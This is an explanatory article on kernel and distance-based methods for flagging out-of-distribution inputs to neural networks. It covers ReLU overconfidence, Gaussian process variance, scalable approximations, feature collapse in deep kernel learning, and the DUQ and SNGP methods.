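# Kernel and Distance-to-Data Methods for Flagging Uncertainty in Neural Networks

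## Why neural networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights on labelled examples until it gives the right class a high probability on most of them. This does not determine what the network returns for other kinds of input. A network trained on handwritten digits still returns ten probabilities for a photograph of a frog, and one of them may be close to 1. Out-of-distribution detection is the study of how to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. One large family of methods measures how far the input is from the training data, using either a kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are) or a distance computed on numbers inside the network.

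### From features to probabilities

Most classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns the input into a vector of numbers called features. The last layer has one weight vector for each class and multiplies the features by each vector to get a raw score for that class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The largest probability is what people usually mean by the network's confidence. The probabilities of the known classes must sum to 1, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these".

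With two classes, the winning class gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two logits. At d = 0 both classes get 50%, and the inputs for which this happens form the decision boundary. Confidence depends on which side of that boundary the features fall and how far from it they lie. The training data shaped the weights, but no term in the formula lowers confidence when an input is unlike that data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about deep classifiers generally. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier, which may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

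A neural network can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. One example is a two-class network that has no bias terms (the constants that layers usually add) and whose units apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input by 5 multiplies every layer's output by 5, including the logits. If the original input gave a logit difference of 2, and so 88% confidence, the scaled input gives a difference of 10 and 99.995% confidence, even though it may look like nothing in the training set.

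Real networks have bias terms, but these only delay the effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves straight out from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so one class's logit eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin and its probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, a condition that trained networks are very unlikely to violate.

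The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the allowed range, networks trained on each of four datasets still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images. Overconfidence was milder on unaltered photographs from another dataset. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, compared with 95% on its own test images.

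Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which don't behave this way. Their logits are sums of terms that each fade to zero as the input moves away from one training point, so the network gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far enough from all the training points. Gaussian processes, which predict from kernel similarities to the training points, can use the same fading.

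The ReLU result also needs updating for networks with layer normalisation, which include transformers and many other current designs. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread, so a larger input no longer produces larger numbers throughout the network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far away the input lies, whereas the output of networks without it can grow without limit. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that output a single number, so it does not carry over directly to softmax classifiers. Even if it did, a classifier could still be very confident far from its training data, because a logit difference that stops growing at 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

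### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Under semantic shift, the classes are new, as when a vision system trained without bicycles is shown one. Under covariate shift, the classes are the same but look different, as when the same system is used at night. Both examples come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

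A network has no right answer to give for a new class, so the best it can do is flag the input. But a good classifier should still correctly identify a familiar object at night. For that reason, *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs with only a covariate shift as in-distribution and reserves the flag for new classes. The standard tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, measure how well a detector separates new classes from ordinary images of familiar ones. Its "full-spectrum" tests also count altered images of familiar classes as in-distribution, so a detector loses points for flagging them.

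Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs barely resemble it. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, near OOD tests typically use photographs of similar things outside those classes, and far OOD tests use close-ups of textures or wildlife pictures. Researchers label datasets as near or far by convention, without measuring their distance from the training data.

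### Kinds of uncertainty and ways to score it

A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain with a larger training set. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. An unfamiliar input should have high epistemic uncertainty, whatever its aleatoric uncertainty, but softmax probabilities do not separate the two. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities spread evenly over the classes, was appropriately high for the ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values for the clothing. The researchers warn that when two networks are trained on the same data, an unfamiliar input can get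 a low entropy from one and a high entropy from the other.

Whether more data would reduce a model's uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where all the training data come from region A, in which labels are coin flips, while the label in region B depends on a hidden fact. More data from region A would not reduce the uncertainty about region B, but a single label from region B would remove it. This seems to be the normal situation in OOD detection, since another million images of cats and dogs would do little to reduce a classifier's uncertainty about aeroplanes.

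A network is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a program that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

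Good calibration on familiar data is also a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested image classifiers on 80 kinds of distorted image. Temperature scaling, one of the methods they compared, divides all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out familiar data. It gave good calibration on clean images, but calibration worsened as the distortion increased. In a separate test on digit classifiers, most of the methods stayed highly confident when the input was a letter.

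A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. AUROC evaluates the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores counts, so AUROC can be high even when a network is confident about unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was mostly higher still. Detection was harder when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, reached 0.80 with tweets as the unfamiliar text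 and only 0.61 with weblogs, whose style is nearer to newspaper prose.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. A stricter measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.85 against house numbers, but it accepted 78% of them at that threshold.

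### The two usual rivals

The detectors that require the least extra computation, almost none, use what the network already outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, flags an input when the top probability falls below a threshold. Later variants use the logits directly, taking either the largest logit or an "energy" score that combines all of them. In 2025, Li and colleagues still rated these scores highly competitive, but found them poor in absolute terms. Over 14 models trained on ImageNet, their average FPR@95 was above 60%, meaning they failed to flag most of the OOD images.

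A deep ensemble takes more computation because it requires training several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five by default on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples, and then average their probabilities. The networks should mostly agree where they had data and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a signal of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the average is 50% cat and 50% dog. If every network gave 50-50, the picture is probably ambiguous. If half gave "cat" a probability near 100% and half gave "dog" the same, the networks learned different rules and the data were not enough to choose between them. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the strongest method under heavy distortion, and that five networks were enough for most of the gain. Ensembles also tend to be more accurate. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025),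 an ensemble of three vision transformers labelled 82.2% of ImageNet images correctly, against 80.7% for a single one.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. On ImageNet, with a standard image network called ResNet-50, a single model took about 3 hours to train and ensemble-based models took about 25. The ten-member deep ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820 on far OOD images, but only from 0.777 to 0.783 on near OOD images, which is very little for eight times the training. The ImageNet members all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably makes them more alike than the original recipe intends, so the figures may somewhat understate the benefit of ensembles. Ensembles also need more storage and computation after training, because every member has to be stored and run on every input. Liu and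 colleagues give this as their reason for wanting a method that needs only one network.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. When the members have converged on the same mistake, they agree, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low. Young proves that in some training regimes the disagreement reflects the training procedure alone, so it can shrink to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains, or result only from the random starting weights.

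Distance methods add the missing comparison between an input and the training data, usually with a single network, but researchers disagree about what makes the distances trustworthy. Liu and colleagues hold that training must force the features to preserve meaningful distances between inputs, since an ordinary network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. Others hold that a trained network's features are good enough to fit a distance or density to without retraining. Li and colleagues distrust the features themselves, because training a classifier only to tell its own classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

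## How a Gaussian process turns distance into uncertainty

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that returns a prediction and a variance for each input. With the most common kernel, the variance rises as the input moves away from the training data, which ordinary neural networks do not offer. The examples here use regression, where the model predicts a number, because the formulas are exact in that case. Classification with a GP uses the same ideas but needs approximations.

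### Kernels and length-scales

The usual kernel for scoring the similarity of two inputs, x and x′, is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2l²)

Here d is the straight-line distance between the two inputs and l is the length-scale, a positive number that sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

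A GP treats the unknown function f as random, and this score, k(x, x′), is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) before the model is given any data. A score near 1 means that the value at one input almost determines the value at the other, while the two values are nearly independent when the score is near 0. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) formally defines a GP as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The distribution over f before the model is given data is called the prior, and its mean is usually zero everywhere.

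### From training points to a variance

Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with measured values y₁, …, yₙ, and each measurement has independent noise of variance σ². For a new input x\*, the standard rules for normal distributions give

mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

K is the n × n matrix of kernel scores between all pairs of training inputs, k\* is the column of n scores between the new input and each training input, and y is the column of measured values. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data, which is 1 for the RBF kernel above. The second term is the amount by which the training data reduce it. The difference is the epistemic uncertainty about f, to which the noise variance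 must be added when predicting a new measurement.

With a single training point and no noise, K is the number 1 and k\* is the number exp(−d²/2l²). The variance is then 1 − exp(−d²/l²), or 1 − exp(−d²) when l = 1. If the measured value is 10, the predictions are as follows.

| Distance from the training point | Mean, l = 1 | Variance, l = 1 | Variance, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
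| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.63 |

The variance rises with distance but levels off. At l = 1, an input at distance 3 and another at distance 300 get practically the same variance, so a GP can be used to flag both but not to tell which is stranger. The same happens with any number of training points. As Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, every score in k\* goes to zero as the input moves away, so the mean returns to its prior value and the variance to its ceiling.

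The length-scale l sets how far an input must be from the training data to get a high variance. At distance 2, the variance is 0.98 with l = 1 and only 0.36 with l = 3. The usual choice of l is the value that makes the measured training values most probable under the model. This choice depends on how quickly those values change from one input to the next, not on what unfamiliar inputs might look like. If the function changes slowly, the fitted length-scale will be long, and some unfamiliar inputs will get a low variance.

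Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on the positions of the training inputs and, when the data are noisy, on how many there are. The measured values y do not affect it. If σ² = 1, one training point leaves a variance of 0.5 at its own location, while ten points at the same spot leave 0.09. The variance therefore depends on how densely the data cover a region as well as on the distance to the nearest point.

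*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) rewrites the variance as k(x\*, x\*) minus a weighted sum of the scores between x\* and the training inputs. With an RBF kernel, the sum resembles a Parzen window estimate of probability density, which places a small bump on each data point and adds up the bumps. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The resemblance is loose because the weights depend on x\* and on the whole training set.

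In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a density to check a neural network, by estimating the density of the network's training inputs and distrusting its output wherever that density is low. The radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues analysed also add up bumps, and Broomhead and Lowe introduced them in 1988.

### The kernel decides what happens far from the data

Bayesian inference, the general procedure of starting from a prior over possible functions and updating it on the data, does not by itself make uncertainty grow with distance from the data. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the prior allows only two functions, and they differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out one of them, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from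 the data.

Other kernels produce the same effect in a GP. The linear kernel for single numbers, k(x, x′) = xx′, describes straight lines through the origin. One noise-free training point at x = 1 gives a variance of x\*² − x\*² = 0 at every input x\*, because one point determines the line. A periodic kernel, which describes functions that repeat after a fixed interval, gives zero variance at every whole number of intervals from the training point.

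Such confidence may be justified. D'Angelo and Henning fitted GPs to noisy samples of a sine wave, and the periodic kernel had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029). But the periodic kernel's uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. They argue that prior knowledge that helps a model generalise can also remove the uncertainty that would have flagged unfamiliar inputs.

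D'Angelo and Henning mainly study the prior that a neural network implies. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and the disagreement among networks drawn from that distribution serves as epistemic uncertainty. Drawing random weights before training also gives a random function, so every architecture implies a prior over functions. This prior has a known form for very wide networks. Each output is a sum of many independent random terms, so it approaches a normal distribution as the width grows, and the network becomes a GP whose kernel depends on the activation function, the operation that each unit applies. This let D'Angelo and Henning study exact Bayesian inference, without the approximations that ordinary Bayesian networks require.

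For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = c |x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where c is a constant, |x| is the distance of x from the origin and θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. The distance between the inputs doesn't appear on its own. Take one noise-free training point x₁, write a for k(x₁, x₁), and test at 100x₁, which is in the same direction but 100 times further out. The prior variance there is 10,000a. The reduction is (100a)²/a, which is also 10,000a, so the variance is zero. This fits the earlier observation that such a network's output scales with its input: the value at x₁ fixes the value at 100x₁.

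Biases break this exact cancellation, but the ReLU kernel still does not measure distance. D'Angelo and Henning found that its scores did not follow the distance between inputs and that its prior variance varied across inputs, so the link between uncertainty and data density fails. When they placed the training data in two concentric rings, an RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU kernel did not. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones when the researchers sampled the weights with a slow but accurate method.

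However, neural networks can have distance-like kernels. An infinitely wide network with cosine units instead of ReLU units has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and in these tests its uncertainty increased with distance from the data. All of these examples used only one- or two-dimensional inputs.

### Cutting the cost

The matrix K has n² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of n³ steps, so doubling the training set multiplies the work by eight. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, K would have 2.5 billion entries and take up about 20 gigabytes. For ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it would take up about 13 terabytes.

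Newer methods relax this limit. Lin replaces the inversion with gradually improving approximate solutions, which can keep memory use proportional to n. Lin reports results on datasets of up to five million examples, though the largest also relied on grid-like structure in the data. Two older approximations, random Fourier features and inducing points, remain standard.

Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced the first in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. The "features" here are random waves, unrelated to the features that a network learns. The method rests on Bochner's theorem, which implies that a kernel such as the RBF, which depends only on the difference x − x′, is an average of cosine waves cos(ω·(x − x′)) over random frequencies ω. A computer can approximate that average with a finite sample:

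1. Draw D random frequency vectors ω₁, …, ω_D. For the RBF kernel, each coordinate comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/l.
2. Convert every input x into a list z(x) of 2D numbers, namely cos(ωⱼ·x) and sin(ωⱼ·x) for each frequency, all divided by √D. Multiplying z(x) and z(x′) entry by entry and adding the results gives approximately k(x, x′).
3. Fit a linear model f(x) = w·z(x), with a standard normal prior on each of the 2D weights in w. After training, the weights have the covariance matrix Σ = (I + ZᵀZ/σ²)⁻¹, where Z has one row z(xᵢ) for each training input.
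4. For a new input, compute the variance z(x\*)ᵀ Σ z(x\*).

The matrix to invert now has 2D rows, however large the training set is, and the computer can build up ZᵀZ one batch at a time. SNGP, Liu and colleagues' method for neural networks, uses this approximation. According to *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021), D, the number of frequencies, is typically between 100 and 1,000. Rahimi and Recht's error bound implies that when D is 1,000, the approximate score for a given pair of inputs is within 0.1 of the true score at least 98.6% of the time.

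Rahimi and Recht's method can train much faster than an exact kernel method, but it can also be much less accurate. On a census dataset of 18,000 records, it trained in 36 seconds and had a lower error than an exact method that took 13 minutes. On 522,000 records of forest cover, it took 71 minutes instead of 44 hours, but it misclassified 11.6% of test cases, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht found that Fourier features suited smooth interpolation better than tasks that depend on remembering many individual examples.

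The approximation can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because cosine waves don't fade with distance. Predictions far from the training data use the same 2D weights as predictions near it, so the better the data determine those weights, the lower the variance everywhere. If the data fix half of the independent combinations of weights, a far-off input gets a variance of about 0.5 on average, where the exact GP would give 1. With too few frequencies, a large and varied training set can therefore make the model confident about almost any input.

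Another approach summarises the training set with m representative inputs, called inducing points, where m is much smaller than n. The simplest way to choose them is to pick training inputs at random. The method then replaces K with K_XZ K_ZZ⁻¹ K_ZX, where X stands for the training inputs and Z for the inducing points. K_XZ holds the kernel scores between the two sets, and K_ZZ holds the scores among the inducing points. Two training inputs then count as similar to the extent that they resemble the same inducing points. The work falls from about n³ steps to nm², which is 10,000 times fewer steps for 50,000 inputs and 500 inducing points.

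Choosing the inducing points well is harder. As Lin recounts, Titsias showed in 2009 how to move them to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the training data. In 2013 Hensman and colleagues rewrote the bound as a sum over training examples, so the model can be trained in small batches. *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2021) notes that the points often gather where the function changes, and that some problems need several hundred of them. A region with plenty of data but a flat function could end up with few inducing points, and the model's uncertainty there would be too high. Titsias's bound limits this problem by penalising poor coverage of the training inputs.

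Depending on the approximation, the variance can shrink far from the data instead of growing. An early version, the subset of regressors, also uses the inducing points to approximate the first term of the variance, k(x\*, x\*). Far from every inducing point, that term approaches zero, and so does the variance. Titsias's version keeps the exact term, so the variance correctly returns to its maximum.

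### When distance carries little meaning

A faster computation doesn't help if the distances are uninformative. D'Angelo and Henning tested this on handwritten digits, using only 1,000 training images at a time because exact GPs require so much computation. They trained each GP to tell apart two digits, labeled −1 and 1, and then used its uncertainty to detect the other eight digits and pictures of clothing. They averaged the results over five pairs of digits.

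| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel loses the advantage it had in two dimensions. On the other digits, the scores varied by about 0.06 from one pair to another, so the gap between 0.884 and 0.892 means little. On clothing, the ReLU kernel did slightly better than any of the RBF kernels, possibly because clothing fills more of the picture with bright pixels and the ReLU kernel's prior variance grows with the size of the pixel values. If so, its scores may reflect brightness more than unfamiliarity.

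D'Angelo and Henning explain the RBF result by looking at individual images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits. This can happen because moving a digit slightly to one side can change more pixels than turning a 4 into a 9. A short length-scale therefore leaves familiar digits with high uncertainty, while a long one gives some unfamiliar images low uncertainty. They found no length-scale that avoided both errors.

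High dimensions make this worse, because distances tend to become alike. Suppose each input's coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. With two coordinates, the distance between a pair of inputs averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 784, the number of pixels in one of these digit images, it averages 39.6, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. An RBF kernel with l = 1 would then give every pair a score of practically zero, and one with l = 40 would score nearly all of them between 0.58 and 0.64. The effect is weaker for real images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but 1,000 training images are still far too few to cover a space with so many dimensions.

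Raw text has no natural measure of distance. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identifying number. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like token 9,000. Counting the words that differ isn't much better, because by that measure "the film was good" is as close to "the film was bad" as to "the film was great".

The usual remedy is to apply the kernel to a neural network's features instead of the raw input. In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) fit a separate GP for each class to the output of one of the network's intermediate layers. They set the threshold for flagging an input on held-out examples, because a noise-free GP has zero variance at its own training points, and any new input would seem uncertain by comparison. They also warn,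 as Liu and colleagues did, that images with different pixels can have the same features, and no kernel can then separate them.

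## The case for training networks to preserve distance

A kernel applied to a neural network's features can flag an unfamiliar input only if those features preserve the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Three methods from 2020 and 2021, DUQ, SNGP and DUE, are based on the view that ordinary training discards these differences. They still measure uncertainty with a kernel, but they change the network so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart in its features.

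### Deep kernel learning and feature collapse

Deep kernel learning combines a network and a GP in one model. If f(x) is the feature vector that the network computes for an input x, the deep kernel is

k(f(x), f(x′))

where k is usually a standard kernel such as the RBF. Training adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's length-scale together. Hinton and Salakhutdinov combined networks and GPs in this way in the late 2000s, and two versions from 2016 and 2017 classified images about as accurately as ordinary networks. Their uncertainty estimates were much less reliable. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, blame feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones.

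Suppose the inputs are points on a plane and the class depends only on the horizontal coordinate. A network can then classify perfectly using this coordinate as its only feature. But if (1, 0) is a training point, the GP gives the distant point (1, 100) the same low variance, because any kernel on that feature treats the two points as identical.

van Amersfoort and colleagues found the same thing in a trained network. They trained it to separate two clusters of points on a plane, and it squeezed the plane almost onto a single line. One point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

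### Why the training objective encourages collapse

A GP's training maximises the probability that the model gives to the measured training values. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this probability is

−½ log |K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where K is again the matrix of kernel scores, σ² the noise variance and y the measured values, and |·| is the determinant. The second term measures how well the model fits the values. The first is a complexity penalty, and it costs less when the determinant is small, which happens when the training inputs look alike to the kernel. An ordinary GP can't move its inputs. A deep kernel can, so the network can reduce the penalty by pushing features together.

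Two training points are enough to see the effect. With σ² = 0.01, the objective has these values:

| Measured values | Kernel score 0 (far apart) | Kernel score 1 (same features) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 and −1 | −1.0 | −98.0 |

The training objective rewards the network for merging inputs with the same target value and heavily penalizes it for merging inputs with different ones. In a classifier, this draws the inputs of each class together.

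Van Amersfoort and colleagues base their general argument on a result by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk. If training can also adjust the overall scale of the kernel, the fit term equals −n/2 at the best setting, where n is the number of training points, so any further improvement has to come from the complexity penalty. If the estimated noise can also shrink to zero, only the network's limited flexibility keeps the objective from growing without limit as features merge. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that inducing-point GPs have the same problem, because their objective approaches the exact one when there are enough inducing points.

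The proof covers only training inputs. The objective has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't directly push their features anywhere. Their features collapse as a side effect when the network discards whatever distinguished them from training inputs. Ordinary classifiers without a GP are under similar pressure, because their training favors stretching the features along directions that separate the classes and does little to preserve other directions.

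### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues give a more general reason why a model should measure how far an input is from its training data. They treat prediction as a game against nature, in which the model assigns a probability to each of K classes and nature then chooses the true label distribution. The training data limit nature's choice on familiar inputs, but nature can choose any distribution on unfamiliar ones. The model should therefore minimise its worst-case penalty.

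Take ten classes and let the penalty be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the model gives every class 10%, the penalty is 2.3 whatever nature does. If it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, nature can choose one of the others and the penalty is 4.6. Any unequal prediction gives some class less than 10%, so the equal one is safest. On familiar inputs the model should keep what it has learned. The best overall prediction is

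p(y | x) = q · p_model(y | x) + (1 − q) · 1/K

where q is the probability that x belongs to the region the training data came from. If the model says 98% cat and q is 0.5, the combined prediction is 54% cat. Liu and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a broad family of penalties.

Reviewers of the SNGP paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, questioned this argument. One asked why the solution to a worst-case problem should depend on the truth, as it does through q. The published paper explains that the theorem takes q as given. The theorem is meant to show that good predictions need q, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate q.

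Liu and colleagues then say that estimating q requires a good notion of distance from the training data, but the theorem does not prove this step. A classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs could also estimate q. Another reviewer similarly objected that it was still arguable why distance should determine a model's uncertainty. The argument supports being cautious about unfamiliar inputs more strongly than it supports using distance to find them.

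The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the SNGP paper, point out that an unfamiliar input may be closely related to a known class. CIFAR-10 has trucks but no separate class for pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier given an image of a pickup truck should lean towards "truck", yet the minimax rule would give all ten classes the same probability.

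### A problem with the definition of distance

Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the distance to the training data. In 2020 they defined that distance as the mean squared distance to the training inputs:

d(x) = average of |x − x′|² over the training inputs x′

If the distance d from an input x to the training data is defined as the average squared distance from x to the training inputs, then d = |x − m|² + V, where m is the mean of the training inputs and V is their average squared distance from m. V is the same for every x, so this definition ranks inputs only by how far they are from the mean. For example, if the training inputs are spread evenly around a ring of radius R, d is R² at the empty centre and 2R² on the ring, so the centre counts as closer to the data than the training inputs themselves.

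The 2022 version averages plain distances instead of squared ones, but this does not fix the problem. The centre is a distance R from every training point, while a point on the ring is on average 4R/π, or about 1.27R, from them.

Liu and colleagues present a GP with an RBF kernel as the classic distance-aware model, but it does not meet either definition in general. In D'Angelo and Henning's test with two concentric rings of data, such a GP was highly uncertain in the empty centre, as it should be. A definition based on the distance to nearby training points would describe its behaviour better. The mistake does not affect the method, because SNGP never calculates the average distance.

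### Which distances the features should preserve

Liu and colleagues set two conditions for a distance-aware network. The last layer must become more uncertain as the features move away from those of the training data, which a GP layer provides. The features must also preserve the distances between inputs. Mathematically, the mapping f must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that there are fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂ for which

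L₁ |x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L₂ |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. The lower bound rules out complete collapse, because two different inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound stops a small change to the input, such as faint noise in a photograph, from moving the features a long way.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method seems to preserve straight-line distance between images' pixel values, which is a poor measure of how images differ. Another pointed out that deep networks are usually thought to work well because they reshape the input space, and preserving the original distances seems to interfere with that.

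The 2022 paper responds that the meaningful distance is a distorted version of the surface one, so bounds on one imply bounds on the other that are looser the greater the distortion. If adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning 100 times as much as the surface distance suggests, the lower bound on feature distance is 100 times weaker relative to the change in meaning. The two sentences must still have different features, but the difference could be too small to noticeably change the kernel's value.

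### DUQ

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith, Teh and Gal introduced in 2020, replaces the softmax layer with a centroid for each class, a point in feature space that represents the class. Each class's score is the RBF similarity between the input's features and the class's centroid. The scores do not have to sum to 1, so if the features are three length-scales from every centroid, every class scores about 0.01, and the low maximum marks the input as unfamiliar.

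DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the training objective to prevent collapse. The gradient measures how quickly the output responds to small changes in the input. The penalty is the squared difference between the gradient's size and a fixed target, so it applies when the output responds either too little or too much.

The gradient penalty adds a lot of computation and is hard to tune. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' later comparison on CIFAR-10, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary network and was less accurate (94.9% against 96.2%). DUQ also can't be used for regression, because its objective treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

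### SNGP: residual blocks and spectral normalization

Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), Liu and colleagues' method, builds on a structure that many networks already have. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing the input, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor a, where a is less than 1. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most ad. The outputs must then be at least d − ad and at most d + ad apart. A network of L − 1 such blocks satisfies

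(1 − a)^(L−1) |x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (1 + a)^(L−1) |x − x′|

The lower bound is positive, so the features never merge completely, but it can be very small. With a = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the network could shrink a distance to about 0.0002 of its original size or stretch it by a factor of about 130.

Spectral normalization limits how much each correction can stretch distances. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. At each training step, SNGP does the following:

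1. Estimate the spectral norm with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose to find the direction of greatest stretch. One round per step is enough, because the weights change slowly.
2. Compare the estimate with a chosen cap, c.
3. If the estimate is larger, multiply all the weights in the matrix by c divided by the estimate.

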